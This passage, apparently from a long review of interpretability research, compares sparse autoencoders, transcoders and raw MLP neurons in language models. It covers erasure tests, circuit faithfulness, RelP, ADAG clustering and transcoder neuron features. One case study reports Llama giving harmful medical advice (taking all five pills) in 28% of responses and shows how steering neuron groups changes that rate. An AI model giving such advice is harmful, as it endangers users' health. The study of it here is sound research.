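The method of removal is a more serious problem. A neuron can be set to zero directly, but to remove a feature, Chen and colleagues encode the activations with the SAE, set the feature to zero, and put the reconstruction back into the model. As they describe it, they compare the result with the original activations, so any damage from imperfect reconstruction counts as an effect of the feature. If reconstruction alone lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.5, ΔProb would be 0.375 before any feature was removed. The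 comparison lacks a control that uses the reconstruction with every feature left in.

The researchers also used different rules to select features and neurons. They chose features whose activation was more than 30% of the maximum, and chose neurons by integrated gradients, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer. Choosing neurons this way should have helped them in the removal test, but they still did worse than the features. It put them at a disadvantage in the monosemanticity test, which took facts of five types, such as official languages and employers, and varied their share of the input from 0% to 100%. The features' activations rose steadily with the share, while the neurons' hardly changed. But the features had been chosen because those facts activated them strongly, so some of the rise was guaranteed.

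In a final test, Chen and colleagues taught the models invented private data, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase it. The feature-based method prevented correct answers to reworded questions about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for the neuron method. It also preserved about 70% of unrelated answers, compared with 20%. The methods again differed in more than their units, because the neuron method deleted each neuron's whole column of output weights, while the feature method deleted individual weights.

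The choice of concepts may matter more than any of these details. Sentiment and a word's first letter are common properties, but few texts mention the capital of Flanders. If rare concepts are the ones in superposition, as the toy models suggest, dictionaries should have a larger advantage on facts than on most of SAEBench. Testing common and rare concepts with the same method would show whether this explains the disagreement.

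### A different kind of neuron

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also favours dictionaries, but its "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream. There is less reason to expect these coordinates to line up with concepts than there is for MLP neurons, so the study can be right about them without contradicting Ye and colleagues.

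They used five sets of labels: parts of speech, named-entity types, news topics, emotions, and the 14 classes of the encyclopedia dataset DBpedia. For each label they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then counted how many units appeared on every list. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 38% for coordinates and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. A few coordinates that are large on nearly every token, like those Dettmers found, would be enough to produce a high overlap.

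Their second measure compares the distributions of a unit's activations across labels. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On news topics, the average was 0.37 for coordinates, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for one with 65,000 features. But a unit can score high without having a single meaning. The imaginary neuron that activates at 1 for dogs, 2 for tax law and 3 for jazz would score 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, and argue that a neuron with clearly separated responses may still count as monosemantic.

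The measure may also favour rarely active units. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one label, so a feature active on a single news article would look perfectly specialised. Fereidouni and colleagues exclude rarely active features from their erasure experiments, but don't mention doing so here. The SAEs whose features were active less often did score higher. Among those with 16,000 features, the one with 116 active at a time scored 0.65 on news topics, and the one with 285 scored 0.57.

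The erasure experiments are stronger evidence because they measure an effect on the model. The researchers suppressed one label after the final block and measured how much more accuracy fell on that label than on the others, on average. Their own method weakens each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target label, so an activation of 3 with a 90% likelihood becomes 0.3. For named entities, the difference was 0.08 with coordinates and 0.51 with the larger SAE. SAEs did better than coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers set whole units to zero instead, SAEs did better in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depends on the erasure method. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on MLP neurons, which would be the relevant comparison for a neuron search.

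### How much the scores can decide

A dictionary used to detect a labelled concept should also be compared with an ordinary classifier that uses all of a layer's activations. Ye and colleagues cite two studies of this comparison, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that SAEs have no clear advantage in practical tasks and sometimes do worse than such classifiers. Someone who only wants to detect a concept may therefore need neither a dictionary nor a single good neuron.

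The SAEBench results rule out a large advantage for these SAEs in finding common concepts in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They don't settle which units are more monosemantic, because a unit can have high probing accuracy and still respond mostly to other things. They are even weaker evidence about control, because hardly any of the RAVEL edits worked and the other removal test is unstable. The erasure results suggest that the real advantage of dictionaries may be in erasing concepts, but the comparisons so far either use the wrong kind of neuron or don't control for reconstruction error.

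## Tracing a model's computation through its neurons

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly score units one concept at a time. Explaining how a model reaches a particular answer requires a circuit, a small set of units and connections that together produce the answer. Researchers have mostly built circuits from SAE or transcoder features because they expected circuits of raw neurons to be far too large. Arora and colleagues tested this in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features.

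### Two scores for a circuit

Their main test is grammatical. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The measure m is how far the right verb's logit exceeds the wrong one's. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

To find out how much of this preference a circuit C accounts for, Arora and colleagues hold every neuron outside C at its average over the dataset and measure m again. They compare the result with m for the intact model, M, and with m when all the neurons are at their averages, written ∅:

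faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

They then do the reverse, holding the circuit's own neurons at their averages and leaving all the others, C̄, as they are:

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

The differences are averages over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better, despite the name, because it means less of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

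Suppose that after "The parents" the intact model puts "are" 4 logits ahead of "is", and that the lead falls to 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average. The neurons then account for 3.5 logits. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. If the other neurons alone give a lead of 1.9, completeness is 1.4/3.5, or 0.4. The circuit can produce 90% of the neurons' effect, but the neurons it leaves out can produce 40%, so the two sets overlap in what they do. If the neurons' contributions were additive, the two scores would sum to 1, and completeness could be calculated from faithfulness.

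*Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit would, on balance, have suppressed the answer. A circuit that scores above 1 on some sentences and below 1 on others could therefore average a perfect 1. Because the attention heads keep running throughout, a good score means that the model needs few *neurons* for the task when all of its attention heads are available.

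### Activations instead of outputs

Arora and colleagues used four sentence patterns. One was the simple pattern, and in the other three the verb came inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers *like*"), after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like *does*"), or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars *have*"). For each pattern, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, put the k highest-ranked units in the circuit, and scored the circuit on 40 new pairs.

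Circuits built from the activations a were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output y, the usual baseline, for similar scores. This is probably because an active neuron adds its whole column of V to the output, and each column has 4,096 entries in this model. A circuit made of output coordinates may therefore need thousands of units to represent one neuron's contribution.

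Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the privileged basis. They also found that importance was distributed less evenly among activations than among output coordinates, so the top few activations accounted for a larger share of the total. The top activations were spread across the model's layers, while the top output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

After this change, circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. The second change, a different way of ranking the units, eliminated the remaining difference.

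### How RelP assigns credit

The most direct way to rank neurons would be to change each one in turn and rerun the model, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at every token position. Gradients are much cheaper, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient of m for every neuron at once. However, a gradient only describes the effect of a tiny change. *Integrated gradients*, the usual remedy, moves a neuron in steps from its value v′ on the singular sentence to its value v on the plural one, and averages the gradient along the way:

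IG score = (v − v′) × average gradient of m between v′ and v

Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which took ten backward passes and still gave only an approximation.

The alternative is relevance patching, from *RelP* (2025). It builds on an older technique that starts from the model's final score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, without losing any of the total. Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time, and applied it to individual MLP neurons. It takes one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model, in which certain nonlinear factors are constants, fixed at the values they had on this input:

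RelP score = (v − v′) × gradient of m in the simplified copy

A gated neuron has activation a = σ(g)·u. In Llama, σ(g) is g times sigmoid(g), so a = s·g·u, where s = sigmoid(g). If g = 2 and u = 3, then s is 0.88 and a is 5.28. RelP holds s constant at 0.88, so the gradient of a is s·u = 2.64 with respect to g and s·g = 1.76 with respect to u. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 5.28 for each input, or 10.56 in total, which is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two such inputs are multiplied, which leaves 2.64 for each.

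The same rule divides the credit among earlier neurons. Suppose neuron P contributed 1.5 to g and 1 to u, and neuron Q contributed the remaining 0.5 and 2:

P: ½(1.5 × 2.64 + 1 × 1.76) = 2.86

Q: ½(0.5 × 2.64 + 2 × 1.76) = 2.42

The shares add up to 5.28, as they should. With ordinary gradients, they would add up to about 11.8, and the error would grow with each layer the credit passed through.

The tradeoff is that RelP ignores some routes. It treats s as a constant, so P's score leaves out P's effect on s. It also fixes how strongly each attention head attends to each word, so a neuron that matters only because it directs attention to the right word would get no score. But these simplifications affect only the choice of neurons. Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness on the original model, where a badly chosen circuit would have low faithfulness.

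### What the 200 neurons establish

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four patterns. RelP only slightly improved circuits of features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and it did not improve those from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them without the paired sentences, or set unused neurons to zero instead of their average values. In Gemma-2-2B, switching from MLP outputs to neuron activations again made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and neurons came close to matching SAE features.

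The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for every position where it matters, so the number of distinct neurons is somewhat lower. For example, in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

The problem of cancelling units, which a commenter raised about Drori's work, could arise here too. Suppose a model's lead of 3.5 logits comes from hundreds of small contributions, while one neuron adds 3 and another subtracts 3. A circuit with only the positive neuron would do well on both faithfulness (0.86) and completeness (0.14), even though the lead comes from the small contributions it leaves out. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their scores gives some protection, because both neurons in such a pair would enter the circuit together. Arora and colleagues seem to have done this, since the circuit they list for one pattern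 includes neurons with negative scores.

The SAE baseline is a weaker point because the SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream. None reconstructed the MLP activations, unlike those of Bricken and colleagues, and the comparison included no transcoders. *Sparse Transformer* suggests that the choice of dictionary matters. It describes a network whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, and compares how well SAEs and transcoders recover them. The transcoder's vectors were on average 53% more similar to the true ones than the SAE's were, and its reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. So neurons may match SAEs trained on outputs and still fall short of a better dictionary.

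However, the set-up favoured the SAEs in one way. An SAE never reconstructs its target exactly, and Arora and colleagues included the leftover error in the circuit as a unit if its score was high enough. Such a unit can make a circuit more faithful even though nobody can interpret it.

The evidence for RelP is also mixed outside this test. On a benchmark for ranking whole attention heads and MLPs, RelP's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.74 for a random ranking, but a simpler method that takes an ordinary gradient at a single point also scored 0.08.

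The task is a larger limitation, because each sentence follows a template and the score compares only two verbs. Grammatical number is also about as common as a concept can be, so from the toy models we would expect good neurons for it. A question about a particular city and state is a harder test.

### From Dallas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a type of transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

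They had no paired sentence here, so they measured each neuron against a baseline of zero. They used the sum of the five highest logits instead of the logit difference between two verbs, and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. They picked out 23 of these by hand, using automatic descriptions of what activates each neuron, and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

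The groups match those from Claude. Arora and colleagues call the match striking because the model and the units are both different. But they already knew the Claude groups when they chose 9% of the neurons to fill them, so the match is less surprising than if an automatic method had produced it.

Steering provides stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked whether the model's top answer changed. Steering five of the six groups could change the answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group never changed the top answer. The model may not need that group once it has "Dallas" and "capital", or other neurons may carry the same information.

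These effects show that the neurons influence the answer. However, a factor of −4 can push a neuron well outside its normal range, and the researchers chose the factor separately for each group. Steering random groups of the same size equally strongly would show how much of the effect depends on steering these particular neurons.

A test of one neuron on 50 such questions is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. According to its description, it activates negatively on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2, a much milder change. For most of the questions, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A single neuron can therefore control the second step while leaving the first intact, at least for questions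 worded this way.

Not every step has such a neuron. Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. They found neurons for individual languages, for meanings such as "hot", and for broader properties such as temperature, but no single neuron for the relation "opposite of".

### Small circuits with confusing parts

A circuit with few units is sparse, even if nobody can say what each unit represents. In the Texas circuit, for example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons is described as responding mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. A "say Austin" neuron promotes or responds to words ending in "un". The labels fit what these neurons contribute to this question, but a search for a Dallas neuron might have missed both "Dallas" neurons.

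The grammar circuits contain similar cases. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, as the task requires. The neuron with the highest score at the end of "The secretaries near the cars" is harder to label. It activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on some Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 12056, which appears at three positions, activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms.

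The arithmetic results support an earlier concern that a neuron with a precise role in sums may do something else in ordinary text. Neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributes when a sum ends in 7, but its description refers to years such as 2017 and 1797 in passages on US presidents and history, though both roles involve a final 7. As a check on their search, Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track a sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in adding decimal numbers. The best AUCs were close to chance.

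Connections make a circuit even harder to read. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons for the grammar task, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to hold faithfulness above 80%. Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections, though it came from a much smaller model built for sparse connections.

They also removed 12 neurons by hand from the Texas circuit and their other case studies. These neurons were active in every dataset and at many positions, so they revealed nothing specific to a task. Leaving them out makes the diagrams easier to read, but the model may still depend on them.

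### Grouping neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), replaces the manual sorting with an automatic method.

ADAG gives each neuron two profiles for every prompt. The input profile records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each earlier token, and the output profile records how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each likely answer. The profiles can reveal a role that the neuron's top-activating passages would not show. In Llama, the eight tokens before a neuron's strongest activation explain that activation well only in the first three layers.

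Two neurons belong together if both profiles are similar. ADAG combines the two similarities, p and q, with a harmonic mean, counting negative values as zero:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

Two neurons that respond to the same tokens (p = 0.9) but have mostly different effects (q = 0.1) get a similarity of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, their similarity is zero. With standard clustering methods, 10–23% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects, compared with at most 0.1% for ADAG. But ADAG's groups were not well separated. With 64 groups, the silhouette score was 0.19, where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are far apart.

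Language models then write a description of each group, and another model scores each description by using it to predict the profiles. On eight groups that people had made for the Texas circuit, automatic descriptions of the inputs did about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 respectively. Automatic descriptions of the outputs did better than the expert's, with 0.81 against 0.65. However, the language model had 20 attempts at each description, and a model also did the scoring.

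On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect by themselves. Clustering recovered groups similar to the hand-picked ones, which answers part of the objection to choosing them by hand, although a person still set the number of groups.

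Arora and colleagues also studied a less tidy problem, in which a user in a hurry has five pills left over and can't remember which to take. Llama gave harmful medical advice, such as taking all five, in 28% of 50 responses. The table shows how this rate changed when they set the activations of a group of neurons to zero or doubled them.

| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful advice at zero | Harmful advice when doubled |
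|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as hoped. The first responds to the word "pills" and seems to promote caution. The second responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice. The label "medication safety deflection" suggests that removing that group should make harmful advice more common, but removing it eliminated such advice. Removing the group labeled "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled harmful advice. ADAG found groups of neurons with large effects, but some of its labels would have misled anyone who used them to predict those effects.

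### Neurons and transcoders on the same prompts

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used ADAG's code to compare neurons with transcoder features, tracing both in Gemma-2-2B on 100 questions about capitals. A language model, given descriptions of what activates each unit, assigned 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of neurons to named groups.

The percentages exaggerate the difference. Patel and colleagues kept about 148 neurons per question and only 45 transcoder features, so that the number of units in named groups would be comparable. Those groups contained 32 neurons per question and 27 transcoder features. But the neuron graphs lacked some important groups. On a question about the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. This suggests that the intermediate step can be harder to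 see in neurons, though the difference may also come from the descriptions or the tracing methods.

In an October 2026 reply, Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that neurons give sparse, faithful circuits "in some settings". They traced neurons with RelP on 30 prompts and measured the replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that passes through the chosen units instead of leftover error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but another kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active, did not. In a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, tracing still led to interpretable neurons for distress and apology.

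Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neuron and transcoder graphs of the same model and noticed that many transcoder features had a matching neuron with similar top-activating passages, effects on the output and connections.

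## How many learned features are neurons already in the model

These matches were surprising. In making the case for transcoders, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that interpretable features are typically combinations of very many neurons. If so, a transcoder feature should seldom resemble any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted how often features do resemble single neurons, then tested whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the MLP.

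### Matching a feature to a neuron

A transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. A gated neuron has three weight vectors: a row of W_up, a row of W_gate and a column v of the output matrix. Counting each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, makes neurons and features comparable.

A neuron with up row (1, 0) and gate row (0, 1) has an activation of about 9 on the input (3, 3), where u and g are both 3. On (−3, 3), u is −3 and the activation is about −9. On (3, −3), the gate is closed and the activation is close to zero. One unit therefore responds to inputs along up + gate, which is (1, 1), and adds a positive multiple of v to the output. The other responds to inputs along gate − up, which is (−1, 1), and adds a positive multiple of −v.

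The measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cos(p, q) = p·q / (|p| |q|)

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder is similar to a neuron's input direction and its decoder is similar to the same neuron's output direction, with both similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close are unlikely to arise by chance, because vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 entries and a random vector would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08 with the closest of a layer's 20,480 neuron directions. In most of the transcoders, neuron features also form a visibly separate group, although the best cut-off varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

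To check whether similar weights also produce similar activations, the researchers took 238 neuron-feature pairs from Gemma 3 4B with closely matching decoders and measured how well the neuron's activation predicts whether the feature is active. The median AUC was about 0.98 or higher for pairs with encoder similarity above 0.7, but only about 0.66 for those between 0.5 and 0.7, though that range contained just 15 pairs. A threshold of 0.7 therefore looks safer than 0.6.

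Even a feature that closely matches a neuron is not an exact copy of it. In layer 22, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, even when the neuron counts as active only if it is among the 32 strongest in the layer. The feature works roughly like the same neuron with a higher threshold. Since a neuron's strongest activations are its clearest, this may partly explain why transcoder features look cleaner than neurons.

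### Few features but many activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for neuron features in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The four in the table all have 262,144 features. The middle columns are for one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model, and use a threshold of 0.6. The last two columns are averages over the second half of the layers and use a threshold of 0.7.

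| Gemma 3 model | Neuron directions per 100 features | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.3 | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 7.8 | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 11.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 16.4 | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary, but they produce about half or more of the activations because they are active so often. In the 4B layer, the average neuron feature is active about 12 times as often as the average other feature, even after excluding features that are never active.

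The dictionary share grows with the model mainly because larger models have more neurons while the dictionaries stay the same size. In the second half of the layers, the number of features in this share stays close to the number of neuron directions, which is two per neuron. The number of neurons doesn't explain the 37.1% for the largest model. That share is about 97,000 features for 43,000 neuron directions, so many directions must have several features each. The rise in the share of *activations* from 57.9% to 82.8% is less reliable than it looks, since the averages with the stricter threshold show no clear trend.

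Other models vary more. In the second half of the layers, neuron features accounted for over half of the activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. The lowest share was 14%, in a transcoder on Qwen 3 1.7B.

Neuron features are much scarcer in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations starts near zero and passes 50% around the middle of the model. Circuits show a similar pattern. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of a circuit's features for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%. In the first third, the share never exceeded 33%. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, which makes them less useful for a transcoder to copy. This would agree with the superposition Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia's early layers.

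### Why an earlier count found so few

Ye and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2025 and emphasised the features that did *not* match. For each of the 16,384 features in a transcoder at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, they found the neuron with the most similar output vector. When people checked a sample of these pairs, those with a similarity below 0.3 almost never had the same meaning, while over 60% of those above 0.9 did. By these thresholds, 66% of the features had no counterpart among the neurons and only 3.2% had a clear one.

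The two papers conflict less than they seem to from these numbers. Ye and colleagues counted each feature once, regardless of how often it was active, and by that count Shabalin and Piotrowski also find that most features have no matching neuron. The layer matters too, because layer 13 is halfway through a 26-layer model, and in Gemma 3 4B neuron features only become common around the halfway point. A threshold of 0.9 also excludes many features that pass at 0.7.

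The treatment of signs probably matters too. Ye and colleagues used the largest positive similarity, but a feature that copies a neuron's negative side has a decoder close to −v and so a similarity near −1. Their method would count that feature as unaligned. In the neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, so if transcoders copy both sides equally, the method would miss about half of the copies. Ye and colleagues' test was more lenient in one respect, because it ignored the encoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not analyse the same transcoder, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

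Ye and colleagues also had a person label samples of about 50 units. Among neurons with a close transcoder counterpart, 46% were interpretable, compared with 18% of neurons without one. The transcoder seems to copy the neurons that are easier to understand. But 28% of the transcoder features without a matching neuron represented a broader concept, so some unmatched features are meaningful. The researchers suggested that the transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the MLP does not use.

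### Whether the transcoder computes the same thing

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs without reproducing how the MLP computes them. Suppose two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are equal throughout the training text. If the MLP outputs x₁ and the transcoder outputs x₂, their outputs match on all of that text but differ if x₁ alone is changed. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, study this kind of failure in a toy network that computes absolute values, and ask when a transcoder recovers the two ReLU neurons that perform this computation.

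Real networks need a test that works without knowing the right answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the Jacobian, the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example, the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0 even though the outputs agree. On a given token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active features, with decoder d and encoder e:

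J = Σ d eᵀ

One can calculate the transcoder's Jacobian for any subset of its features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was about the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the remaining features.

A score of 0.3 is low, but no sparse approximation could reach 1. In late layers, the same number of real neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder. Their score was most of the way to the maximum for any matrix with so few components.

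Part of this result follows from the definition of a neuron feature. The similarity between two terms of the form d eᵀ is the product of the similarities of their decoders and encoders. A feature that passes the 0.7 threshold for both therefore has a similarity of at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with its neuron's contribution to the Jacobian. The low score of the other features is more informative, because a feature that faithfully combined several neurons would also have improved the match. However, the Jacobian only describes responses to very small changes in the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoder and the MLP respond alike to larger changes, such as removing a concept.

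### Training the same dictionary twice

If a feature reflects something in the model, a transcoder retrained from different random weights should learn it again. Dictionaries often fail this test. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run.

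Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of features active on each token, in this case 64. The two transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 with its own.

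| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the others. In the largest, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Making the dictionary about 30 times wider added only 12,200 recurring features, for a total of 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron directions. The pattern also held for two SAEs trained on the same MLP's output, where 83% of neuron features and 1.2% of the others recurred.

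A feature that fails to recur across runs can still reflect something real. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no two directions from different runs have a similarity above 0.67, so the test would find no match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, conclude that this happens in SAEs. The unstable features they studied had little individual effect on the model and responded mostly to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that different runs divided differently.

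More seriously, the claim that only neuron features are stable depends on the type of transcoder. JumpReLU transcoders give each feature its own learned threshold instead of fixing the number of active features. One with 262,000 features had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of its recurring features did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in their appendix but do not explain it. The Gemma transcoders in the prevalence table are all JumpReLU, so the most striking prevalence figures and the strongest evidence about stability come from different types of transcoder.

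### Features that stay where they started

Training begins from random weights, and a feature whose weights barely change has learned little. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up nearly at right angles to their starting directions. For the other features, the median similarity between trained and starting encoders was 0.48, and many were above 0.8. Neuron features are active more often, but this did not fully explain the difference.

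JumpReLU again gave a different result. The researchers had saved the starting weights for only one JumpReLU transcoder. In that transcoder, most of the features that were ever active had moved far from where they started, whether or not they matched a neuron.

A dictionary with so many nearly random encoders can still work. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss, which measures how well the model still predicts text. The gap was larger when a probe used five of their features to detect a concept. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

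If features tend to stay near their starting point, it makes sense to choose a better one. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried *neuron initialisation*, which starts each encoder at a randomly chosen neuron direction with 10% noise added and starts the decoders at zero. In a dictionary of 256,000 features, the share of encoders with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the share of decoders from 12% to 93%. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output slightly less accurately. In one comparison with 32 active features per token, the share of the output's variance it failed to reproduce rose from 19.5% to 20.9%.

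So a transcoder can do about equally well with features that are much closer to neurons. This weakens the argument that a feature without a matching neuron must represent something that neurons lack. But many features barely move during training, so the closer match under neuron initialisation is not evidence that training prefers neurons. Under the stricter definition, 69% of the features in one such dictionary were still not neuron features.

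### Running the model on a few neurons

A *replacement model* runs with sparse substitutes in place of its MLPs. If it makes the same predictions as the original, the substitutes contain what the model needs. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and compared the result with transcoders on two measures. One is the fraction of the variance in the MLP's output that the substitute fails to reproduce. The other is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities p and the replacement's probabilities q:

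KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical, and 0.04 when the original gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the replacement gives them 80% and 20%.

The pruned neurons did badly on both measures at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the unexplained fraction was above 1, so a constant guess at the average output would have been more accurate. This is probably because the model rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and removing most of the neurons upsets the scale. The researchers therefore trained a linear correction for each layer:

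ŷ = W_recon y + b

Here y is the output of the pruned MLP. The correction changes what each neuron adds to the output, from v to W_recon v, but not which neurons are active or how strongly.

With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders in every model tested, but their unexplained variance was still higher. Adding a skip connection, a second linear map directly from the MLP's input to its output, reduced the unexplained variance without improving the predictions. The paper is inconsistent about how much the skip connection helps the neurons. The main text describes the gap on Gemma 3 4B as partly closed, whereas the appendix ranks neurons with a skip connection ahead of transcoders on reconstruction. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which Shabalin co-wrote, had found that a skip connection also helps transcoders reconstruct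 the output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained the neurons' correction partly to reduce KL divergence, and the published transcoders had no such training. Training the same correction on top of a transcoder would show how much of the neurons' advantage comes from the neurons themselves.

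### Counting characters and adding numbers

Two case studies revisit behaviour that other researchers had already explained. A model has to track how many characters are in the current line to start a new line at the right point in fixed-width text. Researchers at Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each respond most strongly at a particular position in the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same thing in Gemma 3 4B, using *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to widths of 30 to 80 characters.

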